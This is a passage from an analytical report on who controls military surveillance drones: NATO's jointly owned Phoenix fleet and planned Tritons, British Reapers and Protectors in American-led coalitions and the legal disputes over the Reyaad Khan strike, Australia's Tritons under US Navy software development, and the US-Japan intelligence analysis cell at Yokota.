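Any state on the route can refuse its airspace. Microwaves & RF's *RQ-4D Surveillance Drone Completes NAGSF Testing* notes that the aircraft need clearance from NATO member countries. Vesti.bg's *Разузнавателен дрон на НАТО прелетя над България* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, describes a Phoenix that changed course several times over Albania on 10 November 2026 before crossing North Macedonia and Bulgaria to the Black Sea. Flight trackers suggested that it was waiting for permission to enter North Macedonian airspace. UA.News' *A NATO reconnaissance drone was spotted over the Black Sea* points out that nobody has confirmed this.

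A member state can withhold its own data from the force, but blocking an intelligence product based on the Phoenix's radar data is harder because no single member owns that data. According to NATO's public description of the force, SHAPE and Allied Air Command request products and all members receive them. The description includes no procedure for one member to block a report or keep it from another.

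### The certificate, the standard and the corridors

Before a state lets a 14-tonne unmanned aircraft fly over its towns, it wants evidence that the aircraft is safe. The usual evidence, for civil and military aircraft alike, is a type certificate, in which an authority confirms that it has examined the design. NATO has no certifying authority, so the programme had Italy certify the aircraft. Italy's military airworthiness directorate spent several years on its analysis and then issued what Stewart called the first military type certificate for any high-altitude unmanned aircraft.

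STANAG 4671 is NATO's standard for this kind of examination. It dates from 2009, reached its third edition in 2019 and covers fixed-wing unmanned aircraft weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms. If a national authority finds that an aircraft complies, other states that have ratified the standard must still approve its flights, but should be able to do so more quickly. Neither Stewart nor the NCI Agency specifies which standard Italy applied to the Phoenix, though the aircraft's maximum weight of 14,628 kilograms is within STANAG 4671's range.

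The standard applies only to aircraft that do not need a pilot at a stick and pedals in normal operation. Software steers these aircraft, and the standard focuses on what could go wrong as a result. An applicant must show, for instance, what the aircraft will do if it loses its control link and how it can end a flight in an emergency. But the standard leaves out "sense and avoid", the ability to detect other aircraft and keep clear of them, until regulators settle the requirements. A drone could therefore meet the standard and still need people to keep other traffic out of its way. A Phoenix flies well above airliners at 50,000 feet, but it has to pass through their altitudes when climbing and descending.

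Corridors reduce that risk by fixing where the aircraft may go. The War Zone described two in 2022, one over Greece and then Bulgaria or Romania, and another over Germany that the German defence ministry had only recently approved. Corridors also discourage more autonomy, because a drone that planned its own way around a storm might leave the airspace it had permission to use. The Italian authorities would probably also have to review any new software that let the drone choose its own route, since they certified a design that flies the route it is given.

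NATO's Phoenix drones have sent code 7600, which signals lost radio contact with air traffic control, on at least two flights over the Black Sea. In May 2025, one sent it shortly after arriving and abandoned its mission, according to *A very long (and strange) day of MAGMA* (2025), from the Italian flight-tracking site ItaMilRadar. On 29 April 2026, another sent it in the same area but continued along its route, according to the site's *NATO RQ-4D Drone Declares Radio Failure Over the Black Sea* (2026). The site took this as a sign that the emergency procedures still worked. A separate code, 7400, signals that pilots have lost control of the aircraft. A US Navy drone sent that code over the Persian Gulf in April 2026, according to The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026). The Phoenix pilots may therefore have had full control on both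 occasions, but a tracking website cannot show whether they chose to turn back or continue, or whether the aircraft followed stored instructions.

Russian media have reported such signals as more serious failures. KP.RU's *Разведывательный дрон НАТО в пятый раз за год потерял связь* (2026), citing an unnamed source of the state news agency TASS, claimed that a Phoenix had lost contact with its ground base over the Black Sea for the fifth time that year. The article does not give the code. If it was 7600 again, the claim is wrong about what failed. The same source also wrongly said that the Italian air force controlled the drone, which may be because the fleet carries Italian military registrations.

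### What the fleet has done since 2021

The fifth aircraft reached Sicily in November 2020, and the force declared an initial operating capability in February 2021. ItaMilRadar's *First Black Sea mission for NATO Phoenix* (2021) recorded a flight to the Black Sea before that declaration, on 13 January 2021. It noted that the aircraft switched off its position broadcast on arrival, whereas American Global Hawks usually left theirs on.

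A NATO official told The War Zone in 2022 that the force had flown "many missions" since October 2021 and produced over a thousand intelligence products on Ukraine and its surroundings. The force held a "surge week" from 11 to 18 May 2022, launching an aircraft every other day. NATO said the fleet flew more hours that week than in a two-month period of 2021. The comparison is hard to judge because 2021 was the force's first year of operations and The War Zone's report doesn't give the hours flown in either period.

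In May 2026, a Phoenix operated from Norway for the first time, at the Ørland air base. Allied Air Command, quoted by Janes (2026), said this was only the third time that the system had worked away from Sigonella. In June, two of the five aircraft were flying from Pirkkala in Finland (Chomsky, 2026). Pilots, sensor operators and analysts continued to work from Sicily. According to the latest published totals, the aircraft had flown about 180 hours and the analysts had produced more than 500 products by 25 June, when NISRF (2026) announced the end of the deployment.

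NISRF described this coverage as "persistent". If the deployment lasted the five weeks (840 hours) between the two announcements and only one aircraft flew at a time, an aircraft was in the air for about a fifth of that period. That is useful for an exercise or for checking on a known site, but a column could move unseen during the long gaps unless another ally's aircraft was watching.

In July, the force supported another NATO activity in the High North and the North Atlantic, according to NISRF (2026). By November, trackers were again trying to follow flights towards the Black Sea. RagusaNews' *La missione record da Sigonella del drone NATO* reports that a Phoenix took off at 01:32 UTC on 17 November and landed at 23:11, with its position broadcast switched off for most of the flight. It left a few hours after a Ukrainian attack on the Kerch bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea.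 The timing led to speculation that it had gone to watch the Russian response, but nobody outside the alliance could establish where it went.

Stewart expected the force to reach full operational capability by 2022, but it was still unfinished in June 2026. Its crews were moving in stages from interim facilities into a new operations centre at Sigonella, and NISRF (2026) described full capability as a future goal.

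### Five Tritons, with no named crews

NATO (2026) announced at its Ankara summit on 7 July that Denmark, Finland, Germany and Norway would buy up to five MQ-4C Tritons. The Triton is a maritime relative of the Phoenix and can fly for 24 hours at an altitude of more than 15 kilometres. Its current users are the US Navy and the Australian air force, according to Yaylali, a correspondent for Defense News. NATO wants the aircraft for surveillance at sea, especially in the Arctic, where distances are long and there are few places to land.

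The plan is at an earlier stage than the word "procurement" in the announcement suggests. According to the manufacturer's press release in Seapower Magazine's *NATO Signals Intent to Expand Maritime ISR Capability* (2026), the four states signed a letter of intent and Northrop Grumman "would" build the aircraft. Nine days after the announcement, Taylor reported in *MQ-4C Triton uncrewed aircraft proposed for NATO surveillance fleet* (2026) that Northrop Grumman and Airbus had signed a memorandum to explore how they might supply the aircraft. The value of $1.215 billion given in Shephard Media's *NATO expands high-altitude intelligence capability with MQ-4C Triton purchase* (2026) is Shephard's own estimate, not a contract price.

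Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said the Tritons would join the alliance's ISR force, according to a transcript from NATO (2026). *Supporting allied capabilities*, a story by the force in Kaiserslautern American, calls them "NATO-owned". These statements suggest the Tritons will follow the Phoenix model, in which a few states pay and SHAPE gives the orders. But neither NATO nor the manufacturer has announced who will fly the aircraft, where they will be based or who will task them. Airbus and other European companies are due to provide command and control, which could range from building the consoles to staffing some of them.

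Tasking could become contentious because at least one of the buyers has needs of its own. *Dronestrategi for forsvarssektoren*, the Norwegian government's drone strategy for the armed forces, says the country's defence plan already includes long-range drones for maritime surveillance. The Watch reported that Norway had earlier proposed its Andøya air base as a hub for them, with the Triton among the options. According to High North News, Norway had also signed a letter of intent on drone cooperation with Denmark. If the NATO aircraft replace that national purchase, Norway will want them over the Norwegian Sea on days when SHAPE may want them somewhere else. The four buyers could ask for guaranteed hours or a say in the schedule, but either would make the fleet less joint than the Phoenixes.

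### Joint ownership and joint control

Joint ownership has given the smaller allies surveillance they could not have bought alone. Estonia has access to the same reports as Germany, and no single government can withdraw the aircraft in a dispute. A Belgian MQ-9B, a relative of the Reaper, also flew more than 400 hours of NATO maritime patrols from Sigonella with Belgian crews, according to the Kaiserslautern American, but Belgium could have ended those flights at any time.

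But access to the reports does not give a state control of the flights. SHAPE decides where the drones go, so Estonia cannot order a Phoenix to look at its border. Under joint ownership, the allies no longer depend on one lender, but they do depend on several suppliers, and the states with the most influence over a flight are those that control something it needs. Italy has the runway and the airworthiness certificate, the countries along the corridors have their airspace, and the Luxembourg government pays for the satellite bandwidth. The United States supplies parts for the radar. Defence Industry Europe's *NSPA signs agreement with U.S. Air Force* reports that the US Air Force will provide components and services through 2040. None of these states can send the fleet where it likes, but some of them could ground it, and the United States could let its main sensor fall out of repair.

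Oversight is divided along the same lines. The Bundestag can question ministers about the German staff and the German corridor, and Italy's parliament can ask about the base and the certificate. Neither has authority over SHAPE. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly brings together legislators from all member states, but it cannot compel NATO's commanders to give evidence. NATO's International Board of Auditors reports to the North Atlantic Council. It examines the accounts of NATO bodies, so it could establish what the force spent on a flight more easily than whether the flight was justified.

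If an Italian member of parliament asked about the 22-hour flight of 17 November, the defence minister could confirm that it left from Sigonella and that Italy had raised no objection. The member would have to ask NATO who requested the flight, what the radar recorded and which governments used the results, and NATO's records on all three are likely to be secret.

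## British Reapers and Protectors in American-led coalitions

Britain owned its Reapers outright, whereas the NATO allies share their Phoenixes. But the Reapers spent most of their service in American-led coalitions over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, where they relied on allies for runways, tasks and sometimes pilots. The Royal Air Force (RAF) withdrew them on 30 September 2025, according to The Aviationist's *RAF Protector RG1s Have Begun First Known Overseas Deployment* (2025). Their successor, the Protector, is the British version of the American MQ-9B. It automates more of the flying and needs less help from allies on the runway, but Britain still shares intelligence with the same partners.

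### Whose crew, whose task, whose rules

In 2010 the RAF controlled its small Reaper fleet from Creech, an American base in Nevada. By 2017 it had ten aircraft and two squadrons, one at Creech and one at Waddington in Lincolnshire. The UK Ministry of Defence said the aircraft had logged more than 70,000 operational hours. A ministerial answer reposted in UKPOL's *Tom Watson* (2014) lists pilots, sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators among the British staff at the two bases. British crews therefore flew the missions and directed the cameras, whichever country the target was in.

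It is less clear whether British crews always launched the aircraft. RAF Reapers used Kandahar airfield in Afghanistan, where civilian contractors assembled them. For later missions over the Middle East, the ministry's manual used a Mediterranean base as its example, but The Aviationist reports that the aircraft were based at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait, with no known operational Reaper flights from Cyprus. In 2014 the House of Commons Defence Committee complained of "apparent inconsistent answers" from ministers about whether Americans had flown British Reapers outside launch and recovery. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, reports in *defence select committee issues report on drones* (2014) that the ministry replied that they never had. The wording of that reply suggests that Americans did sometimes launch and land British aircraft, so a British pilot could take over a Reaper after an American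 had launched it.

The coalition's air operations centre assigned tasks to Reapers, as it does for other large aircraft. Commanders could also ask to divert one in mid-flight. The government told the Defence Committee in July 2014 that Britain had sometimes asked to divert an American Reaper, but that the United States had never asked to divert a British one, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Reap and Sow… The British RAF's MQ-9 RPAS*. The statement probably refers to urgent requests outside the daily tasking order, because that order routinely assigns one country's aircraft to meet another's needs.

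British crews followed British rules of engagement no matter who set the task. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Anas Sarwar and Philip Dunne*, Dunne, then a defence minister, told the Commons that Reaper pilots "remain in full control of the aircraft at all times" and obey the same rules as pilots in a cockpit. Reaper pilots could consult lawyers and policy advisers during a flight.

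Britain's representative could use a national veto, known as the red card, to keep a British aircraft out of a task. But the veto covered only Britain's part in an operation, so the coalition could still send another country's aircraft to the same place. British officers also held posts in which they approved other countries' attacks. Air Marshal Greg Bagwell told the inquiry behind *The UK's Use of Armed Drones* (2018) that such an officer "could well be authorising an American or Iraqi aircraft" to strike. The report was by the APPG on Drones, an informal cross-party group of British parliamentarians.

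The officer and the pilot in Bagwell's example may be following different rules of engagement, which creates a legal problem. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, legal responsibility for a military act may lie with the government, the chain of command and the last person to issue the command authorising it. On that reasoning, a British officer could be legally responsible in Britain for an attack that an American pilot carried out under American rules.

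Because Reaper crews worked from home, their only break in a three-year tour might be annual leave or a training course. Airmen who deploy abroad usually do so for up to six months and then recover at home. Crews at Creech told the ministry's researchers or commanders that the drive home gave them useful time to readjust. American studies in 2013 found no difference in rates of mental illness between pilots of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, though a 2017 study of British personnel recommended that commanders watch for accumulating fatigue.

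### How much of the flying was surveillance

The ministry puts surveillance at more than 80 per cent of missions, classifying each mission by the task the crew received. The footnote for this figure cites a United Nations report from September 2013, so the figure predates the fleet's move to the Middle East. According to the ministry's answers to freedom of information requests, Reapers used weapons on 20 per cent of their missions over Iraq between October 2014 and September 2015.

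The two figures measure different things, although they appear to confirm each other. A crew ordered to strike may return without firing, and a crew sent on surveillance may end up firing. Neither figure counts hours or shows a Reaper's part in attacks by others. A Reaper can mark a target with its laser, or give coordinates to another aircraft carrying satellite-guided bombs, without using its own weapons. The crew did not fire on at least four-fifths of Reaper missions over Iraq, but that figure does not show how many missions contributed to a strike.

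Surveillance also provides much of the evidence about a strike, since Reaper crews often keep the aircraft overhead afterwards to assess the damage they caused. The APPG on Drones counted more than 1,700 British strikes in Iraq and Syria, by all types of aircraft. The ministry had confirmed only one civilian casualty from them. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, told the APPG's inquiry that such a record suggested the ministry's monitoring was "not fit for purpose". A camera above a collapsed building cannot show who was inside, so a low count may be due as much to casualties the camera missed as to careful crews.

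### Britons in American squadrons

Some British personnel flew American drones as "embedded" members of American units. They took their daily orders from the American chain of command but remained Britain's legal responsibility. The British government did not seek Parliament's approval for their postings.

When an RAF pilot at Creech flies a British Reaper for a British squadron, British rules of engagement apply and a British representative can refuse a task, a power known as the red card. An RAF pilot embedded in an American squadron there flies an American Reaper, which the red card does not cover, even if the squadron receives a task over a country where Britain is not at war. Unless London attached conditions to the posting, the pilot has to recognise during the mission that an order may be lawful under the American interpretation but unlawful under the British one, and then refuse it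 personally.

The second pilot faces a serious risk. Combatant immunity protects members of the armed forces from prosecution for killings that comply with the laws of war, but only in an armed conflict. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in 2016 that people who helped allies to use lethal force outside armed conflict might face prosecution for complicity in murder. Its examples of such help included supplying intelligence from surveillance, so the warning applied to analysts as well as pilots.

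The APPG on Drones wanted ministers to seek Parliament's approval before embedding anyone with authority to carry out drone strikes, except in exceptional circumstances. It also asked for regular reports on the number of embedded personnel, where they worked and what they did. Reporting their locations and roles in detail could be awkward for the United States as well as Britain, because it might reveal where an American squadron was operating. A confidential report to a committee would avoid much of the problem.

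### What the Protector does for itself

The Protector can take off and land on autopilot while a distant crew supervises by satellite. American Reaper squadrons have also adopted this method. When the first Protector reached Waddington in 2023, the RAF planned to begin by testing satellite links, taxiing, take-off and landing.

Flying's *Royal Air Force Receives First Protector RG Mk1 Combat Drone* also lists "detect and avoid" equipment, another name for the "sense and avoid" ability that NATO's airworthiness standard leaves out. Such systems typically use radar and position signals from other aircraft to detect traffic, then calculate a manoeuvre. Software that only recommends a turn is at level 4 on Sheridan's scale, while software that turns the aircraft unless the pilot objects in time is at level 6. The difference matters most when the link is lost, because the pilot can't act on a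 recommendation.

Like NATO's Phoenix, the Protector needed a type certificate. The UK Ministry of Defence noted in 2017 that manufacturers had built few remotely piloted aircraft to any defined airworthiness standard, partly because the aircraft carried no people. They could still endanger people on the ground, so regulators kept most of them in segregated airspace, which other traffic may enter only under strict control. Britain's Military Aviation Authority granted the Protector its Military Type Certificate on 29 April 2025, according to Shephard's *UK RAF's Protector programme hits new milestones, more aircraft expected this year*.

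| Feature | Work it removes | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic take-off and landing | Steering by hand on the runway and during the final descent | Deciding when to take off, watching the approach and abandoning it if necessary |
| Satellite launch and recovery | Keeping pilots beside a distant runway and handing over to the mission crew after the climb | Fuelling, inspecting, arming and repairing the aircraft |
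| Detect-and-avoid equipment | Much of the work of keeping all other traffic away | Talking to air traffic controllers and answering for safe separation |
| Certification for shared airspace | Reserving a separate block of sky for each routine flight | Planning the route and getting permission from each country on it |

None of these features takes over the work of the sensor operator or the analysts. The crew still has the same three members as a Reaper's, according to РБК-Україна's *Російські кораблі біля Британії вперше під наглядом дрона Protector*, a Ukrainian news report that cites the Telegraph.

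Satellite launch also does not eliminate handovers, which played a part in all three of the American crashes described at the start. If crews work eight-hour shifts, an 18-hour Reaper flight needs three mission crews, with two handovers between them and two more with the launch crew, one after take-off and one before landing. A 40-hour Protector flight needs five crews and so also has four handovers, but these all take place between crews at the same base and need not happen close to the ground.

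### From Waddington to Akrotiri

On 12 May 2025 a Protector flew from Waddington to Marham, an RAF base in Norfolk, to show that it could divert to a second airfield. The RAF reported that this short flight required coordination with civilian and military air traffic controllers and the Civil Aviation Authority. Protector entered service the following month. The RAF's *Protector Enters Service with Royal Air Force* calls it the first remotely piloted system authorised to fly in British airspace. This must mean airspace shared with ordinary traffic, because the Army's Watchkeeper drone had made test flights over Britain years earlier.

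By mid-October, Protectors were flying from Akrotiri, a British base on Cyprus, to the south of the island, apparently for training. The Aviationist's *Protector RG1s Have Flown First Confirmed Missions Over Middle East* (2025) then reported two flights across Israel and Jordan towards Iraq and Syria. It presumed they were part of Operation Shader, the British campaign against Islamic State. If flight trackers missed no earlier flight, Britain had no drone over the area for about a month after the Reapers retired.

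Moving from Kuwait to Akrotiri changed which states could stop a British flight. In Kuwait the RAF needed a host government's runway, while Akrotiri is on territory that Britain kept when Cyprus became independent. With satellite launch, the RAF also no longer needs to borrow American pilots for take-off. But aircraft on this route still have to cross Israel and Jordan, and Operation Shader remains part of an American-led coalition.

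Protectors can also fly to Akrotiri from Britain. In June 2026 one flew there from Waddington through French, Italian, Maltese and Greek airspace, covering more than 2,000 nautical miles in about 13.5 hours. The RAF says Reapers could not operate routinely in civilian controlled airspace and had to reach their theatres by restricted routes or other means. The distance helps to explain why the RAF still needs Akrotiri. Published figures for the Protector's endurance range from just over 30 hours to more than 40. A return flight between Waddington and Cyprus would use about 27 of those hours, not counting the onward flight to Iraq.

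That autumn, the Protector made its first operational flights in British airspace, helping the Royal Navy monitor Russian ships. It was unarmed and provided more than 10 hours of surveillance, according to Airforce Technology's *New RAF Protector drone tracks Russian warships*. In the same period, two Navy ships shadowed one Russian frigate for a fortnight, so the drone's work was more of a trial than a patrol. The ministry did not publish figures on how much the drone improved detection or how many helicopter flights it saved.

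In November 2026, nine of the 16 Protectors on order had reached Waddington. Shephard's *RAF Protector fleet grows as UK maritime surveillance role takes shape* reports that two more were on the British military register and due by the end of the year, with the last to follow in 2027. РБК-Україна reports 11 deliveries, possibly because it counts those two. In 2025, Janes reported that the RAF planned to reach full operating capability in 2026. With deliveries continuing into 2027, the RAF could meet that date only if full capability required fewer than 16 aircraft.

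### The strike on Reyaad Khan

In July 2014 the government assured the Defence Committee that British Reapers raised no particular problem over the laws of war or targeted killing. The following year a British drone killed Reyaad Khan and Ruhul Amin, two British citizens, in Syria. Parliament had approved operations in Iraq but not yet in Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron told the Commons that the strike was "a new departure", because a British aircraft had never before attacked in a country where Britain was not involved in a war.

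The legal dispute was about whether the rules of armed conflict applied. Under those rules, a state may attack members of the opposing force because of their role in it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights understood British policy to allow lethal force outside armed conflict only as a last resort to prevent an imminent terrorist attack. The government defended the Khan strike as part of the armed conflict with Islamic State in Iraq, and denied that it had a policy of targeted killing. The committee concluded in 2016 that Britain did have a policy of using lethal force abroad outside armed conflict. If the conflict in Iraq covered Islamic State members across the border, as the government's account implied, it might also cover members in other countries.

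According to the APPG on Drones, the committee also rejected the government's blanket position that the European Convention on Human Rights did not apply to drone strikes. In January 2017 the Attorney General set out a broader reading of when an attack counts as "imminent". Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar, told the APPG's inquiry that the same reasoning could justify a nuclear first strike on North Korea. His example is extreme, but it shows the weakness of a loose definition, which leaves the state that wants to attack to decide whether the threat is close enough.

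The ministry's own doctrine added to the confusion. Its 2017 manual described "a practice of targeting suspected terrorists outside of the armed conflict itself", which was close to what the committee had found and ministers had denied, but the ministry later deleted the line. The amended edition states that British use of armed force will always be consistent with the country's legal rights and obligations, and refers readers to the Attorney General's speech. The ministry may have deleted the line because it was a drafting error, or because it was accurate and embarrassing.

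The intelligence on whether Khan posed an imminent threat was secret, so the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, reviewed it. In 2017 it concluded that Khan had been a "significant, ongoing and imminent threat", but it criticised the government for withholding information the committee needed to judge independently whether the strike was lawful. Its finding therefore supports the ministers' assessment of Khan but does not establish whether they could lawfully kill him.

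The Joint Committee recommended a wider mandate for the intelligence committee. No single committee could examine a whole drone strike, because the Defence Committee covered military operations, the intelligence committee covered intelligence, and some matters might fall under neither committee's remit. The intelligence committee also needed the prime minister's consent to examine the intelligence behind a targeted killing. The APPG on Drones reports that the prime minister blocked an investigation into an American strike that had killed British citizens, even though Britain had worked closely with the United States.

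The government said that it would inform Parliament before any strike outside the areas where Britain was party to an armed conflict. It refused to give Parliament its targeting policy or the guidance on how officials choose targets. When parliamentarians and journalists asked for more information about civilian casualties, it answered that disclosure could harm the effectiveness or security of the armed forces. That objection is reasonable for the details of a live operation but weaker for general criteria. The United States and Israel had published detailed guidance, and the APPG found no evidence that doing so had reduced what their forces could do.

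### When allies act on British intelligence

Parliament can debate a strike by a British aircraft once ministers have announced it, but ministers do not have to tell Parliament when an ally carries out a strike using British surveillance. Evidence to the APPG's inquiry suggested that British intelligence had contributed to American targeted killings in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan. That evidence came from outside witnesses, and the government dismissed almost every request for information, so the APPG could not establish how often this happened or whether any of the intelligence came from a Reaper.

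The APPG argued that Britain was probably responsible under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility. Under that article, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act shares responsibility if it knows the circumstances of the act. The APPG reasoned that Britain must have known about the widespread allegations against the American drone programme. But Britain could have known about the allegations without knowing how its ally would use a particular report. The argument would be stronger where British staff had discussed a target with their American counterparts, but outsiders cannot see records of such discussions.

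British courts had long avoided ruling on British help with foreign drone strikes by declining to judge the acts of foreign governments. In January 2017 the Supreme Court held that this doctrine did not prevent claims against British authorities for their own part in such acts. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Drones took the judgment to mean that courts could hear a case about help with a drone strike. A claimant would still have to show that British intelligence had contributed to the strike, probably without access to that intelligence.

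The APPG suggested that Parliament could close the gap by giving the intelligence committee a wider mandate and more resources, setting up a new group from existing committees, or creating an independent reviewer like the one who examines terrorism laws. The APPG also wanted ministers to publish guidance on passing intelligence for allied air strikes. It cited as a precedent the rules the government published in 2010 for officials who exchanged intelligence about detainees. Those rules had allowed public debate about when Britain should share information, without revealing what it shared.

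Such guidance would now have to cover signals as well as pictures. In June 2026 the ministry released images of a Protector at Akrotiri with a pod called Outdragon under its right wing. According to Cyprus Mail's *RAF deploys advanced spy drones to Akrotiri* (2026), Outdragon detects and tracks signals from devices such as mobile phones and routers. If a British crew located a phone in Syria and the coordinates went to an American headquarters, Britain could not use its red card to take them back, and the signal alone would not reveal who was carrying the phone.

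## Australian Tritons and the US–Japan analysis cell

Two Pacific arrangements divide control over surveillance drones differently from the coalitions in which Britain flies. Australia owns and crews its MQ-4C Tritons, but the US Navy runs the programme that develops their software. Japanese analysts at Yokota, an air base near Tokyo, study video from American drones alongside American colleagues, but the United States commands the aircraft.

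### One squadron, two bases

Australia has ordered four Tritons, and the first three arrived in 2024 and 2025. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) expects the fourth in early 2028. The aircraft are based at Tindal in the Northern Territory, while 9 Squadron, which operates them, has its headquarters at Edinburgh, an air base near Adelaide more than 2,000 kilometres to the south. Air force staff at Tindal handle taxiing, take-off and landing, and contractors do all the maintenance, according to Australian Defence Magazine. The squadron controlled its first flight from Tindal and later flew the aircraft and operated its sensors from Edinburgh. A Reaper's remote split operations work in much the same way, but both of the Triton's control stations are in the country that owns the drone, so no host government can refuse a launch, as Italy could at Sigonella.

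Once the crew has set an operating area, speed and altitude, the Triton flies itself between waypoints, as a Global Hawk does. A tactical coordinator manages the sensors. The radar covers a full circle, which suits a search for ships, and software helps classify what it finds. On this description, the Triton is at about level 2 on Clough's scale, the same as NATO's Phoenix. It can also descend quickly through cloud to look at a ship more closely, which the Global Hawk is not built to do. Descending takes it from the nearly empty air above 50,000 feet into altitudes that other aircraft use.

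Australia declared that the Triton had reached initial operational capability on 22 September 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *RAAF Declares Initial Operational Capability for MQ-4C Triton and MC-55A Peregrine*). According to the Australian National Audit Office's (2025) data sheet on the project, this milestone requires the air force to finish testing only one role, maritime surveillance, and to have either fixed any problems or found "an agreed way forward". The squadron's buildings and systems must also be able to support one orbit, meaning one patrol area that aircraft take turns to cover. Full capability requires all four aircraft, ten trained crews and tests of every role.

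The four Tritons Australia has approved may be too few to keep one on patrol continuously, and only three are in the country. Australia's 2016 defence plan had allowed for up to seven, which Australian Defence Magazine describes as enough for one continuous patrol plus an aircraft for local tasks.

### Who changes the software

New software can change what a Triton does without altering the airframe. An upgrade before the US Navy's first deployment added a collision-avoidance system, more radar modes and the ability to control several aircraft at once, according to Shephard Media's *MQ-4C flies with upgraded software suite*. Whoever decides what goes into an upgrade therefore influences how much the aircraft does for itself and how many aircraft one crew can supervise.

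The US Navy largely makes that decision for Australia's aircraft. Under a cooperative agreement the two countries signed in June 2018, Australia pays a share of common costs based on its share of the combined fleet. NAVAIR's *U.S. Navy, Australia sign agreement for Triton UAS* (2018), an announcement from the US Navy's aircraft procurement command, says the agreement allows Australia to "influence future design and development". Australia does this partly through staff inside the American programme. It had supplied eight by 2019, according to NAVAIR's *U.S., Australia work side-by-side on Triton UAS development*, and one of them trained as a tactical coordinator in a US Navy crew. But this influence is not a veto, and when the Navy split the main upgrade, IFC-4.0, into two increments, Australia had to plan its own milestones around the new schedule.

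Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, supplies and installs the software, and does some of this work for Australia under American contracts. NAVAIR's *Installation of Australian Ground Segments*, a contract notice from September 2023, records an order for the company's San Diego business to install Australia's main control stations, test them on site and provide their software. A later US Navy contract, worth $169.7 million, supports American and Australian Tritons until May 2028. Australia is contributing $19.5 million, or about 11 per cent, according to GovCon Exec's *Northrop Grumman Secures $170M Contract for Triton Drone Maintenance for US Navy*. According to the contract wording in Defense Daily, the work includes engineering for proposed changes to the aircraft and its control systems.

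None of these announcements explains whether Australia can reject an update or keep an older version. Australia would have good reasons to accept most updates. Its Tritons are identical to the US Navy's apart from minor details such as markings, so the two fleets can share spares, training and technical data. If Australia kept its own software version, it would gradually lose the savings from sharing and would probably have to pay the full cost of that version. The buyers of NATO's planned Tritons will face the same choice.

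Australia has its own safety check through its military airworthiness system, which issued the Triton's operating permit in September 2024. The rules behind the permit also cover airworthiness after the aircraft enters service, so software that changed how a Triton avoids traffic would presumably need an Australian review. The airworthiness authority could restrict flights or ground the fleet, but it could not make the US Navy change the software.

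Sense-and-avoid equipment shows how little control a minority partner has. Australia paid the United States A$63.5 million towards developing it and a weather radar, so that Tritons could use more airspace and fly in worse conditions. By June 2025 it had paid its whole contribution but received no equipment under that arrangement. The US Senate had cut the Triton's development funding for 2023–24. According to the audit office's sheet, some features the partners had funded were unlikely to reach the aircraft because other capabilities had priority, but work had begun on new requirements that might still meet the "intent" of sense and avoid. A note elsewhere in the sheet still lists the function in the second increment.

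The sheet lists this shortfall as 1 per cent of the project's scope. That seems low for an aircraft designed to descend towards ships through shared airspace. The collision-avoidance system from the earlier upgrade helps only partly, because systems of that type detect other aircraft only by their transponder signals.

American budget decisions have also delayed the Australian programme. In February 2020 the US Navy proposed to pause funding for new Tritons for two years. Congress softened the proposal, but uncertainty had already led Australia to postpone its own construction work, and it moved its target for initial operational capability back by 24 months.

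### What Australia's Parliament has learned

Australia's Department of Defence prepares the project sheets, the audit office reviews them, and Parliament receives them in an annual report on major projects. The sheets account for the money in detail. The Triton project had an approved budget of A$2,444.3 million at 30 June 2025, of which Defence had spent A$1,478.2 million. The sheet's entries for contracts with the US government add up to A$1,022.3 million, or 69 per cent of that spending. A separate A$355.7 million facilities project covered the new hangars, pavements and offices at Tindal, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026).

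Parliament learns much less about when the aircraft will be ready and how well it works. Defence withheld its forecast dates for initial and final operational capability from the published sheet. This is common. According to Australian Defence Magazine, 20 of the 21 project sheets in the previous year's report had information altered or removed before publication, although the auditors had received it. The Triton sheet does list major risks, including a shortage of spare parts, difficulty connecting the aircraft to Defence's networks, and too little test data to support declaring initial capability. The sheet was current only to June 2025, so it cannot show how Defence dealt with the shortage of test data before declaring initial capability 15 months later.

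The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judged in *MQ-4C* that the reliability of one Triton configuration was unlikely to sustain the planned pace of operations. It also recommended that the US Navy develop and demonstrate a way to extract signals-intelligence data from the system. Further findings are in a classified report from May 2025. These problems matter to Australia because its aircraft are nearly identical. However, the version numbers in the American report do not match those in the Australian sheet, so an Australian senator who read both documents could not tell which problems applied to the aircraft at Tindal.

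### Sharing the pictures at Yokota

American and Japanese defence ministers agreed in September 2022 to analyse intelligence together, and the Bilateral Intelligence Analysis Cell opened at Yokota on 29 November. The Japan Times (2022) reported that its initial sources included American Reapers on a temporary deployment to Kanoya, a Japanese naval air base, where they had begun flying that month. One of them crashed in August 2023 after the confusion over its throttle. U.S. Forces Japan's *U.S., Japan Hold Bilateral Intelligence Analysis Cell Opening Ceremony* (2022) describes the cell's job as analysing information from "assets of both countries", but doesn't name any Japanese aircraft.

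*718 IS Airman supports U.S.-Japan Bilateral Intelligence Analysis Cell* (Carriere, 2026) gives the fullest account of the cell's work. American and Japanese analysts sit together to examine video from remotely piloted aircraft, and their reports go to defence leaders in both countries. The cell has four multinational teams. One, led by an American reservist with eight people under him, shared intelligence with Japan's Defense Intelligence Headquarters. Australians had joined the cell by October 2024, according to a 10th Air Force photograph caption, *U.S., Australian, and Japanese Bilateral Intelligence Analysis Cell (BIAC) members*.

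It is harder to establish which aircraft send data to the cell now. American Global Hawks moved permanently from Guam to Yokota in June 2026, according to The Aviationist's *Guam’s RQ-4B Global Hawks Permanently Relocate to Yokota Air Base* (2026). The analysts work at the same base, but that does not mean they receive data from these aircraft. The article describes an aircraft that takes images and tracks movement by radar, whereas Carriere describes analysts watching video.

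Since the analysts work side by side, both countries probably see at least some of the same video as it arrives. On NATO's scale for sharing drones, that would put the Japanese analysts at level 1, if the video reaches them over a network and not directly from the aircraft. Carriere and U.S. Forces Japan do not explain whether the Americans can withhold a feed, whether Japan may store the raw video or only the finished report, or whether either country needs the other's consent before passing material to a third country. The question of consent became more important once Australians joined the teams.

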